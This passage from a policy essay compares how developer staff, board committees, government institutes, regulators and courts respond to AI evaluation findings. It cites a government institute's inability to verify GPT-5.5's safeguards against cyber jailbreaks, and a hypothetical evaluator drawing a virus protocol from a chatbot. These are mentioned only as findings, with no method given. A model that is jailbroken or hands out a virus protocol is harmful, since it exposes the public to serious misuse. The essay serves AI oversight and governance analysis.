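The developer's own staff can act fastest. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, faster than any regulator could have. Relying on the developer's staff works well when the developer wants to fix the problem and the repair is easy. If the repair would delay a launch, the engineers who hear about the flaw may lack the authority to insist on it.

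A government institute can find a serious flaw and still have no way to check that the developer has fixed it. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That may well be true, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. An institute with the power to delay the release until it had repeated its tests could have settled the question.

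OpenAI's board committee has used its power to delay models, but as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, the public does not know when or why. So outsiders cannot tell whether the committee steps in for serious findings or only when a delay would do the company little harm.

Courts and regulators depend less on the developer's cooperation, but they usually act late. Suppose an evaluator gets a virus protocol from the chatbot on Monday, and the developer plans to release the chatbot on Thursday. The developer's staff could patch the flaw by then, and a board committee could postpone the release if it met in time. The AI Office could ask for documents, but it probably wouldn't finish reading them before the release, and a lawsuit would take even longer.

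Speed matters less if the finding is that a developer has misdescribed its testing for two years. Its staff may have written the misleading statements, and its directors may have approved them. A court can order the developer to hand over its messages and its managers to testify under oath, which no evaluator in the voluntary cases could do. Waiting a year for a forum that can compel answers may therefore be better than getting a quick reply from the people whose conduct is in question.
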